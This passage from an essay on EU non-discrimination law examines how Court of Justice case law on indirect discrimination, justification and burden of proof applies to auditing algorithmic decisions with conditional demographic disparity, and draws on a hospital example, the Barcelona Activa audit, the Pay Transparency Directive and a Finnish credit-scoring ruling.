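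In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the condition. The Court of Justice thought this gap did not look considerable on its face. Women's rate was 89% of men's, so the condition would also have passed the American four-fifths test. The gap looks larger when measured by the people excluded, 31.1% of women and 22.6% of men. When the case returned to the House of Lords in 2000, a majority found that the gap had lasted long enough to count but accepted the government's justification, so the two women lost. The Court of Justice set no minimum percentage, so auditors cannot take a legal threshold from its ruling.

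### Whose composition matters?

*KfH Kuratorium für Dialyse und Nierentransplantation* (2024) concerned a German dialysis provider with more than 5,000 employees. Its collective agreement provided a 30% overtime supplement only for hours worked beyond a full-time employee's normal hours. Two women who worked part-time as carers, at 40% and 80% of full-time hours, therefore received no supplement for working beyond their contracted hours unless they exceeded the full-time limit.

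The rule disadvantaged part-time staff, 84.74% of whom were women, but women also made up 68.20% of the full-time staff, whom it did not disadvantage. The German Federal Labour Court asked whether indirect sex discrimination also requires the advantaged group to contain considerably more men than women. The Court of Justice answered that it does not. According to an English summary of the ruling by ETUCLEX, a trade union website, the test is whether the rule disadvantages a significantly higher proportion of women than of men.

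The Court prefers to compare the share of women affected with the share of men affected, among everyone to whom the rule applies. In this workforce, about 58% of women and 35% of men worked part-time. Plain statistical parity compares these same rates if the rule's disadvantage is treated as the decision.

The alternative test would have been impossible to pass here. Men were 23% of the workforce and full-time staff were 47% of it, so even if every man had worked full-time, men would have made up just under half of the full-time group. Such a test would leave women with almost no protection in professions where most workers are women, including much of health care.

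The Court also described the directive's approach as qualitative. A national court must ask whether the rule is by its nature likely to disadvantage one sex, and statistics are only one kind of evidence for this. The national court must also decide whether the figures are reliable and show more than chance or short-term effects. In Germany, half of women and 13% of men work part-time, according to Mondaq's *Overtime pay for part time workers*, so the disadvantage to women from a rule that disfavours part-timers is unlikely to be specific to one employer.

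In December 2024 the Federal Labour Court applied the ruling and found indirect sex discrimination. Global Workplace Insider's *Transparency of remuneration* (2025) reports that the court relied on the share of women among the part-time employees covered by the collective agreement, which was more than 90%. The claimant received the time credit she had asked for and 250 euros in compensation.

### When the disadvantaged group has no single ethnic origin

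A claimant alleging discrimination based on ethnic origin may face a further obstacle. In Jyske Finans (C-668/15), decided in 2017, a Danish finance company asked a loan applicant, a Danish citizen, for extra proof of identity because his driving licence showed that he was born in Bosnia and Herzegovina. The company asked for a passport or residence permit from anyone born outside the EU and the European Free Trade Association, and said it did so to comply with anti-money-laundering rules.

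The Court of Justice found no direct or indirect discrimination on grounds of ethnic origin. Country of birth is only one factor that may indicate someone's ethnic origin, along with language, religion, culture and traditions, and a country can be home to several ethnic groups. For indirect discrimination, the claimant had to show concretely that the practice disadvantaged people of a particular ethnic origin. It was not enough that the practice generally disadvantaged people who were not ethnically Danish.

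This restriction is troubling because a lender could disadvantage many minorities at once and argue that it had singled out none of them. Tobler notes that the Court has so far required a "particular" sub-group only for ethnic origin and religion, and calls the case law confusing. Member states may give more protection, and some national laws omit the word "particular". A gap between "migrants" and everyone else may be informative to an auditor but still not prove what the directive requires. Separate figures for each ethnic origin would fit the Court's test better, where there is enough data.

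### When the burden of proof moves

Under Article 8 of the Racial Equality Directive, a claimant need only establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The defendant then has to prove that there was no breach. The other equality directives have similar rules.

In Dupnitsa, the company would have had to show that it chose and kept the pylons exclusively for objective reasons unrelated to ethnic origin. National courts must also ensure that a defendant's refusal to disclose information does not defeat the purpose of the directive. This does not give claimants a general right to see a model or its data, but a company's refusal to disclose information may count against it.

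Danfoss (1989), a case about opaque pay, is still useful for opaque models. A Danish employer adjusted individual wages in a way that employees could not follow. According to a summary by Odbor kompatibility s právem ES, a Czech government department for compatibility with European law, the Court ruled that if a pay system totally lacks transparency, a woman need only show that women earn less than men on average across a relatively large number of employees. The employer must then prove that its practice is not discriminatory. The woman does not first have to separate the effects of training, experience or any other factor, which she could hardly do without knowing how the system works.

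The case note *Discrimination* describes Enderby (1993), in which a British speech therapist compared her pay with that of a clinical psychologist and a pharmacist. The employer replied that each profession had bargained for its pay separately, without sex bias in any of the negotiations. The Court of Justice held that this was not enough to justify the difference. The employer would have satisfied conditional statistical parity if the bargaining unit were used as the legitimate factor L, because the pay gap was between units.

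Some claims need no group statistics. In October 2025 the German Federal Labour Court ruled on the claim of a department head who relied on one male colleague's salary instead of the median pay of the men in her comparison group. Simmons & Simmons' *Federal Labour Court Eases Equal Pay Claims* describes the ruling as extending the presumption of pay discrimination. An individual comparison suits a claim of direct discrimination, whereas an indirect claim depends on how a rule affects a group.

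### The three parts of justification

The modern test for justifying indirect discrimination comes from *Bilka-Kaufhaus v Webers Von Hartz* (1986). A German department store restricted access to its pension scheme for part-time employees, most of whom were women. The store said it wanted to discourage part-time work because part-time staff generally refused to work late afternoons and Saturdays. The Court held that a measure affecting far more women than men is lawful if it meets a real need of the business and is appropriate and necessary for meeting that need.

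The directives now express the formula as a legitimate aim pursued by appropriate and necessary means.

A legitimate aim is a genuine objective that the law accepts and that is unrelated to discrimination. EU law has no closed list of such aims. Tobler finds that the Court accepts most aims fairly easily and examines the means used to pursue them more strictly. In CHEZ, preventing fraud and protecting people from dangerous electrical connections were legitimate aims, but the company still had to prove how much tampering had occurred in the district and why a serious risk remained after so many years.

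A measure is appropriate if it can achieve its aim and the defendant pursues that aim consistently. The overtime rule in KfH failed this part of the test. It made extra hours cheaper for the employer when a part-time employee worked them, which encouraged employers to ask part-timers first rather than discouraging overtime, as the rule's supporters claimed. The Court also rejected the argument that the rule prevented unfairness to full-time staff, because paying part-timers a supplement from their first extra hour would treat them as full-time staff were already treated.

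Means are necessary if no other suitable measure would achieve the aim with less harm to the group. In CHEZ, the Bulgarian commission pointed out that other electricity companies had returned their meters to normal height and used other techniques against tampering. The referring court mentioned press reports of remotely readable meters that would alert the company to tampering. If such measures would work, putting the meters on pylons was not necessary.

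The Court added that even when there is no equally effective alternative, the disadvantages must not be disproportionate to the aim. It told the national judges to consider the stigma, the residents' interest in checking their consumption, and the fact that most of them had done nothing wrong. The Court left the final assessment to those judges but said that the practice seemed impossible to justify. Tobler notes that the Court seldom reaches the stage of weighing the disadvantages against the aim.

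The strictness of the test depends on the defendant and the protected ground. In Seymour-Smith, the Court allowed a government pursuing social policy to rely on means it "could reasonably consider" suitable, but general claims that a rule encourages recruitment were not enough. In CHEZ, it said that courts must interpret justification strictly where a difference in treatment concerns ethnic origin. A hospital defending a model under the Racial Equality Directive should therefore expect to produce evidence about that model, including whether another model would identify patients equally well with a smaller gap between groups.

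### Three points at which a legitimate factor can enter

Suppose patients from group B challenge the hospital's original model, which flags 35% of group A and 20% of group B. Comorbidity accounts for the entire gap, and the hospital could rely on that fact at three points.

| Point in the test | How the hospital could use comorbidity | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|
| Comparable situation | Patients with high and low comorbidity have different needs, so the court should compare only equally ill patients | The claimants must establish facts that suggest worse treatment of people in a comparable situation |
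| Proof of disadvantage | The figures should cover only patients ill enough to benefit from the clinic | The claimants must show a gap among those patients |
| Justification | The gap exists, but it results from giving places to patients at higher risk | The hospital must prove a legitimate aim and appropriate, necessary means |

At the first point, a difference in comorbidity could end the case before the hospital has to defend its model, because the groups may not be in a comparable situation. This argument fits best in direct discrimination, where the definition requires a comparable situation, and in equal pay. Whether it succeeds depends on the purpose of the measure. Illness is clearly relevant to who needs a heart clinic, but probably not to who should receive an appointment letter in a language they understand.

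At the second point, comorbidity determines which patients the statistics include. Royal Copenhagen supports some narrowing of the group, because it limits the comparison to workers in a comparable situation. KfH supports a wider comparison, because it starts with everyone to whom the rule applies. If the hospital screens all 2,000 patients with the model, the claimants can reasonably insist on figures for all of them. Counting only high-comorbidity patients would remove the 15-point gap by leaving out the 500 patients in group A and 800 in group B whom the model seldom flags.

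At the third point, the court accepts that group B is at a disadvantage and asks the hospital for its reasons. Passing conditional parity would help the hospital show that comorbidity rather than ethnic origin produced the gap, but it would not show that comorbidity predicts heart attacks well enough for this purpose or that no less harmful model exists.

The calculation is the same at all three points, but the burden of proof differs, so defendants have an incentive to introduce their factors early. The electricity company tried to do this with tampering, but the Court required it to argue tampering as a justification, and the company had offered no evidence for it beyond "common knowledge".

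## Can conditional parity serve as evidence of indirect discrimination?

A claimant who alleges that a model discriminates indirectly will usually need statistics. The Court of Justice has never prescribed which ones, so each side can choose the figure that suits it. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) proposed conditional demographic disparity as a common starting point for cases about automated decisions. It is the manuscript of the article behind the Lancet review's legal claim.

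Within each stratum, which they label R, an auditor looks at the people whom the decision disadvantaged and the people whom it benefited, and works out the protected group's share of each:

D_R = protected people disadvantaged in stratum R ÷ all people disadvantaged in stratum R

A_R = protected people advantaged in stratum R ÷ all people advantaged in stratum R

Conditional demographic disparity exists in the stratum if D_R > A_R. (The letter A stands for "advantaged" here and has nothing to do with group A.)

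In the altered version of the hospital example, the model flags 60% of group A's high-comorbidity patients but only 50% of group B's. It flags 10% of low-comorbidity patients in both groups. Flagged patients receive extra care, so those the model does not flag are disadvantaged.

| Patients | Group B's share of those not flagged | Group B's share of those flagged | Disparity | Gap in flagging rates |
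|---|---|---|---|---|
| High comorbidity | 33.3% (100 of 300) | 25.0% (100 of 400) | 8.3 points | 10 points |
| Low comorbidity | 61.5% (720 of 1,170) | 61.5% (80 of 130) | 0 | 0 |
| All, without conditioning | 55.8% (820 of 1,470) | 34.0% (180 of 530) | 21.8 points | 17 points |
| Average of the two strata, weighted by size | 51.7% | 48.8% | 2.9 points | 3.5 points |

Conditioning on comorbidity reduces the disparity from 21.8 points to an average of 2.9, but all of the remaining disparity falls on the sickest patients.

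### Where the "gold standard" comes from

Wachter and colleagues use the term "gold standard" for a passage in Seymour-Smith, the case about the two-year condition for unfair dismissal claims. The Court wrote that the "best approach to the comparison of statistics" was to compare the proportions of men who could and could not meet the condition with the same proportions for women. Counting the people affected was not enough, because the count depends on how many men and women work. Wachter and colleagues find the same approach in Voss and Villar Láiz, which concerned part-time work, and in Maniero, which concerned scholarships and ethnic origin.

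They concede that the Court has often ignored its own advice. In Gerster, it noted that 87% of part-time staff in the Bavarian civil service were women, but did not examine the full-time staff. In Bilka, it disregarded the department store's figures, which showed that women made up 72% of the workforce and received 81.3% of the pensions.

The passage in Seymour-Smith supports only part of the proposal. The Court compared all men with all women in the workforce, without conditioning on factors such as industry or qualifications. Its advice therefore supports using plain demographic disparity as a measure, but using conditional demographic disparity needs a further argument.

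Wachter and colleagues use a hypothetical selection procedure to argue that conditional parity meets the legal standard. An employer sorts applicants into groups with the same relevant attributes, splits each group by ethnic origin, and selects the same top percentage from each subgroup. This treats the subgroups equally, and the selection rate depends only on the relevant attributes. Any set of decisions that satisfies conditional parity could have come from such a procedure. The argument works only if the attributes are acceptable reasons for different selection rates, which a court may still have to decide.

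Their case against the courts' other habit is more convincing. They detect in many rulings a test they call negative dominance, which requires the protected group to make up most of the disadvantaged people and only a minority of the advantaged ones (D > 50% > A). This works fairly well for women, who are about half the population, but badly for small minorities. Suppose a company with 100 white and 10 black employees disadvantages all 10 black employees. It can avoid a finding of discrimination under this test by also disadvantaging just 10 white employees, because black employees are then no longer a majority of those affected. Demographic disparity disappears only if the company disadvantages all 100 white employees.

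Negative dominance also allows a defence that Wachter and colleagues call "divide and conquer". A company could split the women it disadvantages into black, white and Asian women, then point out that none of these groups is a majority.

KfH, the 2024 ruling on overtime pay, came after the proposal but supports its use of demographic disparity. Women were a larger share of the part-time staff than of the full-time staff, so the overtime rule fails the proposed comparison. Under negative dominance, the rule would have passed, because most of the full-time staff were women too. The Court of Justice of the European Union did not treat this as an obstacle to the claim. But its preferred comparison, like the one in Seymour-Smith, did not condition on anything, so KfH neither strengthens nor weakens the case for conditioning.

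### Zero together, but different in size

Conditional demographic disparity compares the groups' shares of each outcome, while conditional statistical parity compares their selection rates. Wachter and colleagues prove in an appendix that equal shares imply equal rates. A slightly more general proof shows how the size of the gap in shares relates to the size of the gap in rates.

Take a single stratum. Let q be group B's share of its patients, r_A and r_B the two groups' flagging rates, and r the flagging rate for the whole stratum, so that r = (1 − q)r_A + q r_B. Flagged patients from group B are a fraction q r_B of the stratum, and all flagged patients are a fraction r. Therefore:

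A_R = q r_B / r

D_R = q(1 − r_B) / (1 − r)

Subtracting the first from the second gives:

D_R − A_R = q(r − r_B) / [r(1 − r)]

From the definition of r, r − r_B = (1 − q)(r_A − r_B). So:

D_R − A_R = {q(1 − q) / [r(1 − r)]} × (r_A − r_B)

The factor in braces is positive whenever the stratum contains both groups and the model flags some but not all of its patients. The disparity is then zero exactly when r_A = r_B. The model satisfies conditional statistical parity if and only if this holds in every stratum.

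When the gap in flagging rates is not zero, the factor determines how large a disparity it produces. In the high-comorbidity stratum, q is 2/7 and r is 4/7, so the factor is 5/6, and a 10-point gap becomes a disparity of 8.3 points. If that stratum contained only 20 patients from group B and the model still flagged half of them, the gap would remain 10 points but the disparity would fall to 1.5 points.

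This is awkward for a measure intended to protect small minorities better. As a yes-or-no test, it treats large and small groups alike, but Wachter and colleagues want courts to look at its magnitude, which shrinks as the group gets smaller. Dividing the shares instead of subtracting them mostly avoids the problem. The ratio A_R/D_R is 0.75 in the original stratum and 0.68 with only 20 patients from group B. Either way, a report to a court should include the selection rates, which the Court prefers to compare.

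### One figure or many?

Wachter and colleagues demonstrate their measure on the admissions records of six Berkeley departments. Women were 46% of the rejected applicants and 32% of the admitted ones, a clear demographic disparity that negative dominance would have missed. After conditioning on department and averaging across departments, weighted by number of applicants, they find that women were 40% of those rejected and 42% of those admitted, a much smaller disparity in the opposite direction.

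They recommend descriptive figures like these over tests of statistical significance. In a system that handles millions of people, even a trivial gap will be statistically significant, but a judge needs to know how large the gap is. They also warn against searching every possible stratum for a disparity, because some will show one by chance. If there was good reason in advance to suspect a particular stratum, the auditor should test it separately; otherwise, they favour the average.

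However, their reading of Department A shows the risk of omitting significance tests. Women were 15% of those admitted there and 6% of those rejected, and Wachter and colleagues attribute this difference to the small number of women who applied. Chance is a poor explanation, because if the underlying admission rates were equal, the probability of the department's 20-point gap would be about 3 in 100,000 on a standard test. An auditor should report both the size of a gap and the uncertainty around it.

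A more important legal issue is who has to do the conditioning. Wachter and colleagues describe the department figures as a possible justification for Berkeley's overall disparity, and under EU law the defendant has to prove a justification. But they also propose conditional figures as the standard evidence of *prima facie* discrimination, which is enough to shift the burden of proof to the defendant. If a court accepted only conditional figures at that stage, the claimant would have to account for the defendant's reasons before the defendant had defended them. That would be hard to reconcile with Danfoss, where women facing an opaque pay system needed to show only a difference in average pay.

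The conditional figures are most useful to a claimant when the disparity remains after comparing equally ill patients. A patient from group B who can show an 8.3-point disparity in that comparison has answered the hospital's most obvious explanation, that the groups differ in how ill they are. If the disparity disappears, the hospital can use that in its justification. The simplest solution is to give the court both the plain and the conditional figures from the start.

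### What happened when researchers trained models for parity

Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues (2023), in *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws*, tested what happens to the conditional measure when developers train a model for plain parity. They used three American datasets that are common in fairness research:

- COMPAS, with 7,214 criminal defendants. The models predicted whether each would be rearrested within two years, and the conditioning variable was prior convictions (none, one to three, or more).
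- Adult, with census data on 48,842 people. The models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the conditioning variable was education.
- Law School, with 124,557 admissions records. The models predicted whether a law school would admit an applicant, and the conditioning variable was grade point average in three bands.

The team trained separate models for gender and race, each with two groups. They required the group with the lower rate of favourable predictions to reach at least a set fraction of the other group's rate. They varied this fraction from 0 (no constraint) to 1 and, for each case, chose a value that seemed a reasonable compromise between parity and accuracy.

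In the table, 1 means equality. "Records" refers to the real outcomes in the data, "free" to a model without the constraint, and "constrained" to the model the team selected.

| Data and groups | Plain parity: records | Free | Constrained | Conditional measure: records | Free | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, gender | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
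| Adult, gender | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| Adult, race | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.49 |
| Law School, gender | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Law School, race | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.71 |

On the COMPAS data, the constraint improved plain parity slightly but made conditional parity much worse. For race, plain parity rose from 0.72 to 0.82 while conditional parity fell from 0.71 to 0.57, a decline that a developer who checked only the overall rates would have missed.

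Both scores improved on the Adult data, but accuracy dropped from 80% to between 60% and 70%. A model that predicted a low income for everyone would have been right 76% of the time. The result for race in the Law School data is more encouraging, since both scores rose and accuracy stayed acceptable. For gender, the unconstrained model was already close to parity, and the constraint made the results worse.

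The scores are harder to interpret than Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues suggest. They always divided the smaller share by the larger, so a low score does not show which group is worse off. They describe the fall on the COMPAS data as possible reverse discrimination in one passage and as evidence of "unethical discrimination" in another, and readers cannot tell from the scores which it was.

They also treat the difference between the two scores as the part of the disparity that the conditioning variable explains. This can't be right for the Adult data. If education explained part of the gender gap, the conditional score should be closer to 1 than the plain score, but in the free model the conditional score was 0.13 and the plain score was 0.47. The two scores also measure different quantities. In the hospital's high-comorbidity stratum, the ratio of flagging rates is 0.83 and the ratio of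 shares is 0.75, although both describe the same patients. To find out how much a factor explains, an auditor should compare quantities of the same kind, as the Kitagawa decomposition does.

The team acknowledge that they used only one conditioning variable per dataset and chose it arbitrarily, without legal experts. We therefore can't tell from the experiments whether any of these models would be lawful in the EU. The experiments do show that training for plain parity can worsen conditional parity, which is enough reason to measure both.

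### A stratified audit in Barcelona

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) provides European data from a service in actual use. It audits Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, which finds candidates for local employers. The agency's analysts search a commercial platform called TalentClue, review the profiles and draw up shortlists. The audit examined about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies from September 2017 to September 2022.

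Shortlisting rates for different kinds of vacancy looked much less fair than the totals. Overall, women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant.

| Vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
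| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Women were at a disadvantage mainly in better-paid and full-time jobs. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of the candidates matched to vacancies but 14.6% of those shortlisted, while in healthcare their share rose by 4.9 percentage points from matching to shortlisting. The agency also matched women to vacancies with a minimum salary that was on average €1,147 lower than for men. A gap in the same direction appeared within 15 of the 20 sectors and was statistically significant in 12, so women's concentration in lower-paid sectors cannot explain the whole gap.

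The totals describe hiring, on which the agency does not systematically collect data from employers, while the strata describe shortlisting. Shortlisting also had an overall gap, of about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 and 1.3 in 2022. Galdón-Clavell presents the contrast as equal totals masking inequality underneath, but some of it comes from looking at an earlier stage rather than from dividing up the candidates.

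The middle salary band also shows how much the choice of measure matters when few applicants are selected. The gap in shortlisting rates is only 2 points. If the band contained equal numbers of women and men, women would be 50.6% of those not shortlisted and 44.0% of those shortlisted, a disparity of about 6.5 points. In Berkeley's Department A, by contrast, a gap of 20 points in admission rates produced a disparity of only 9 points. A lawyer could make either case look more or less serious by choosing one measure over the other.

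The Barcelona figures are conditional on salary, hours and sector, which are features of the vacancy. An employer would probably point to candidates' qualifications, skills or experience, but the data contained nothing about these. Galdón-Clavell writes that this gap "prevents conditional parity analyses". Gender was also missing from 24% of the records. The agency could argue that the men it shortlisted for better-paid jobs were better qualified, and the audit could not refute this.

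That would not necessarily end a legal case. Analysts kept no record of their search terms or their reasons for leaving candidates out, and the agency did not know how TalentClue ranked profiles. A court that applied the reasoning of Danfoss to recruitment might well find the stratified gaps enough to require an explanation, which the agency would struggle to give.

### Why the figures cannot decide the case

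Weerts and colleagues argue that no metric could amount to legal compliance. They say judges reason about a case as a whole, instead of following the decision tree of rules and exceptions that people often picture, and the meaning of the rules changes as new cases arrive. Non-discrimination law also has several purposes, including redress for historical injustice, fairer distribution of opportunities and protection of dignity. Equal treatment may be enough for one purpose while another requires the decision-maker to correct for existing inequality, but a metric has only one idea of equality built into it.

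Two of their examples show that the same factor can justify a disparity better in one case than in another. In YS v NK, a measure that cut a certain type of large pension affected more men than women. Advocate General Juliane Kokott, who advised the Court, reasoned that this was probably because men earned more and held more management positions. Because the measure did not deepen the existing economic inequality between the sexes, it needed less justification. In the other example, an employer bases new recruits' pay on their previous salaries. Women then receive less because they earned less before, and Weerts and colleagues think this could be indirect discrimination, since it perpetuates the gender pay gap. Conditioning on past earnings might remove the disparity in both examples, but it would be a much better defence for the pension measure than for the employer.

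They also note that the Court rarely relies on statistics. In Schnorbus, for example, it did not need figures to find that a preference for job applicants who had done military service disadvantaged women, because only men had to serve in Germany. A compulsory baseline statistic would make such obvious cases harder to bring, especially for claimants with no access to data.

In "Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated", Wachter and colleagues agree with most of this. They describe their measure as part of an "early warning system" and say that only judges can decide whether a disparity is illegal or justified. Courts would also choose the conditioning factors, decide how much disparity is too much, and determine the population to which a rule applies. Wachter and colleagues accept that developers may be the only ones who can produce the figures, and that calculating them requires collecting or inferring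 data on protected characteristics.

The disagreement is therefore about how much a common procedure would help. Wachter and colleagues think it would stop companies from choosing the metric that makes them look best and give claimants something to ask for. That seems right, provided companies do not also choose the conditioning factors. Weerts and colleagues are right that an agreed formula would leave open the hardest question, which is why a given factor should excuse a disadvantage.

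### A conditional comparison in EU law: the Pay Transparency Directive

The EU legislature has partly answered that question for equal pay between women and men. The Pay Transparency Directive (Directive 2023/970) requires larger employers to report pay gaps both overall and within categories of workers who do the same work or work of equal value. The comparison within categories is conditional, and the value of the work is the legitimate factor.

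The directive requires employers to judge the value of work by objective, gender-neutral criteria. These must include skills, effort, responsibility and working conditions, and any other factors relevant to the job. Employers can't simply treat every job title as a category of its own.

An employer must carry out a joint pay assessment with workers' representatives if three conditions are met:

1. The average pay of women and men differs by at least 5% in any category of workers.
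2. The employer has not justified the difference by objective, gender-neutral criteria.
3. The employer has not remedied the unjustified difference within six months of reporting it.

Suppose a company pays every technician €40,000 and every administrator €30,000. It employs 80 men and 20 women as technicians, and 20 men and 80 women as administrators. Men earn €38,000 on average and women €32,000, a gap of about 16% of men's pay. Whether the company must carry out an assessment depends on how it values the jobs. Within each job the gap is zero, so no assessment is required if the jobs are separate categories. But if the two jobs are of equal value, all 200 employees belong in one category, and the 16% gap is more than three times the trigger.

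Under the directive, legitimate factors are considered in two separate steps. The value of the work determines which workers are compared. The employer must then justify any other reasons for paying them differently, such as seniority or performance. This avoids the main weakness of using conditional disparity as *prima facie* evidence, which is that an employer could reduce the reported gap merely by considering a factor relevant.

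In other respects the test is weaker than conditional statistical parity. It compares averages, so differences in opposite directions can cancel out within a category. A 5% gap triggers an investigation but does not define discrimination. A woman can still bring an equal pay claim where the gap is 4%, and an employer may be able to justify a gap of 6%.

Only Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovakia transposed the directive into national law by the deadline of 7 June 2026, according to L&E Global's *EU Pay Transparency* (2026). Greece followed by late July. Davies (2026), in *Gender Pay Transparency Directive*, reported that on 22 July the Commission had restated its commitment to enforcing the directive. In September, 22 member states had still not fully transposed it, according to Euractiv's *Règles de transparence salariale* (2026). Belgium, Estonia and Poland had adopted parts of it, and 13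 others were working on draft laws.

Until a member state transposes the directive, a worker cannot enforce it directly against a private employer. She can still rely on the right to equal pay in Article 157 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, but she may have to do so without the pay figures for her category. The directive does not require the first reports until June 2027, and then only from employers with at least 150 workers.

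## What makes a factor legitimate in law?

EU law has no list of approved variables. A court decides whether a rule is justified for a particular purpose, so a factor that is legitimate in one model may be unacceptable in another. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2025) uses postcode as an example. A home insurer can use it to estimate flood risk, because it carries information about terrain and past flooding. A university cannot learn anything about an applicant's merit from a postcode, which would probably act as a proxy for race in admissions.

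In *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law*, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020) describes the Princeton Review, an American tutoring service whose prices varied by neighbourhood and were higher where many people of Asian descent lived. He presumes that the company only wanted to raise its profits. A European court would still have to decide whether the higher prices met a real business need, and evidence that postcode predicts flooding would not justify a tutoring company's prices.

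To justify a factor, the defendant has to name the aim it serves, show that it predicts what the model uses it to predict, and show that a less harmful means would not serve that aim as well. The Court of Justice has applied these requirements most often in cases about pay.

### Mobility, training and seniority

The EU rule on job classification, quoted in *Equal Pay* (2019), requires employers to use the same criteria for men and women and to exclude sex discrimination from the classification system. Criteria that favour men can still be lawful. In Rummler (1986), a German printing company graded jobs partly by the muscular effort they required. The Court allowed this if the work really needed strength, but the system as a whole also had to consider other abilities, including ones in which women might do well, as far as the work permitted.

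Danfoss, the case about opaque pay, shows how closely the Court looks at individual factors. According to Odbor kompatibility s právem ES, the company paid individual supplements based on mobility, training and seniority, among other things. In the union's figures, which covered 157 workers, men earned 6.85% more than women on average. The Court gave a separate answer for each factor, and two for mobility because the word could mean two things.

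| Factor | Why it might disadvantage women | What the employer must show |
|---|---|---|
| Mobility, meaning adaptability to different hours and places | Family duties may make women less flexible | That it matters for the employee's specific tasks |
| Mobility, meaning quality of work | There is no reason to expect women's work to be worse in general | The employer cannot justify a systematic disadvantage |
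| Training | Women may have had fewer opportunities to train | That it matters for the employee's specific tasks |
| Length of service | Women may have started work later or had more career breaks | Nothing specific, because experience usually improves performance |

The Court reasoned that if rewarding quality of work systematically left women with less pay, the employer must have been applying the criterion unfairly, even though quality seems a highly legitimate reason to pay someone more. An auditor who conditioned on managers' ratings of quality would no longer see the pay gap that the Court treated as evidence that the ratings were unfair.

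Training and adaptability had to matter for the employee's specific tasks. In a pay model, a certain diploma could easily correlate with higher past earnings, but that would not show that the diploma helps anyone do the job.

### When seniority needs a justification

The Court soon became less willing to accept length of service as a legitimate factor. Nimz (1991) concerned a rule in the Hamburg public service that counted only half of some part-time employees' years towards a higher salary grade. The Court held that whether the rule was objective depended on the circumstances, in particular on how the type of work related to the experience employees gained from a given number of hours.

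This left employers unsure whether they had to justify seniority pay until the Court settled the matter in Cadman (2006). Bernadette Cadman worked for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, where four men in her pay band earned about £4,000 to £9,000 a year more than she did because they had served longer. The Court confirmed that rewarding experience is a legitimate aim and that length of service is generally an appropriate way to achieve it. An employer has to prove that it is appropriate for a particular job only if the worker provides evidence that raises serious doubts.

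Lexnet's *Jurisprudence of the European Union*, a collection of case notes, describes Cadman as only a "precision" of the Danfoss principle, and gives this as the reason the Court did not limit the judgment's effects in time. In practice the change helps claimants, because they can use evidence to challenge a factor that the Court had seemed to accept outright.

A later British case against the same employer shows what that evidence might look like. In Wilson, the tribunal found that experience improved inspectors' work for about five years, but the pay scale rewarded service for ten. In 2009 the Court of Appeal agreed that the claimant could challenge the length of the scale as well as the decision to have one. The same objection could apply to a clinical model. If a model adds the same risk for every extra illness, but the fifth illness doesn't change the chance of a heart attack, the hospital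 can justify using the number of illnesses as a factor but not adding risk for the fifth.

### Justifying part of a gap

Under Enderby (1993), a factor may justify only part of a difference. The speech therapist earned £10,106 a year and the pharmacist £14,106. The employer cited separate pay negotiations and a shortage of candidates that, it said, had forced it to offer pharmacists more.

The Court of Justice accepted that a shortage could be an objective economic reason for higher pay. If the national court could determine precisely what proportion of the increase came from market forces, it had to accept that part of the difference as justified. If it could not, it had to assess whether market forces had been significant enough to justify some or all of the difference. For example, if an extra £1,000 would have been enough to attract pharmacists, the employer would have justified £1,000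 of the £4,000 gap and would still need a reason for the other £3,000.

A court could use the Kitagawa decomposition to calculate this proportion, but the result would depend on the weights. In the altered hospital example, comorbidity could account for anything from 12 to 15 of the 17 percentage points. The court would have to choose a figure or use the broader assessment instead.

The decomposition would also give the same result for a factor unrelated to heart disease if the numbers were the same, so it cannot establish that the factor justifies any of the difference. In Enderby, the employer had to show that the shortage had actually pushed up pay. Pay is also easier to divide than most model-based decisions. A tribunal can award a therapist the unjustified part of a difference in salary, but a hospital cannot give a patient part of a clinic place.

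### The Finnish credit-scoring decision

In 2018, a Finnish tribunal examined the factors in a credit-scoring system. The case began in July 2015, when the credit company Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a man in his thirties from a sparsely populated rural area who was trying to buy building materials online. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, the company first told him it did not have to give a reason, then said it had relied on a credit rating from an outside service that used statistical methods.

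The man had no payment defaults in the company's own records or in the credit data file, a register of defaults. The system therefore scored him on his place of residence, sex, age and first language. It used population data to calculate the percentage of each group with a poor credit history, and gave fewer points to members of groups with a higher percentage. Svea Ekonomi neither asked about his income or finances in the application nor looked into them.

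The man complained to the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, who investigated for more than a year before taking the case to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal. Men received fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. He would have received the credit if he had been a woman or if his first language had been Swedish. Sargeant and Magnusson report that the difference between Finnish and Swedish speakers remained after conditioning on the other variables. People whose first language was neither Finnish nor Swedish were also disadvantaged.

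The tribunal accepted that lending is a for-profit business and that assessing creditworthiness is a legitimate aim. But it understood creditworthiness to mean "an individual's credit behaviour, credit history, income level and assets". A lender could not base its decision solely on a model of how other people behaved. The lender should have considered the man's income, spending, debts, assets, liabilities as a guarantor, employment and type of employment contract.

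| Variable | Why the tribunal rejected it |
|---|---|
| Sex | EU law prohibits its use as an actuarial factor in financial services |
| First language | It separated applicants along ethnic lines without an acceptable justification |
| Place of residence | The company had not shown that general data about an area prove anything about one resident's ability to repay |
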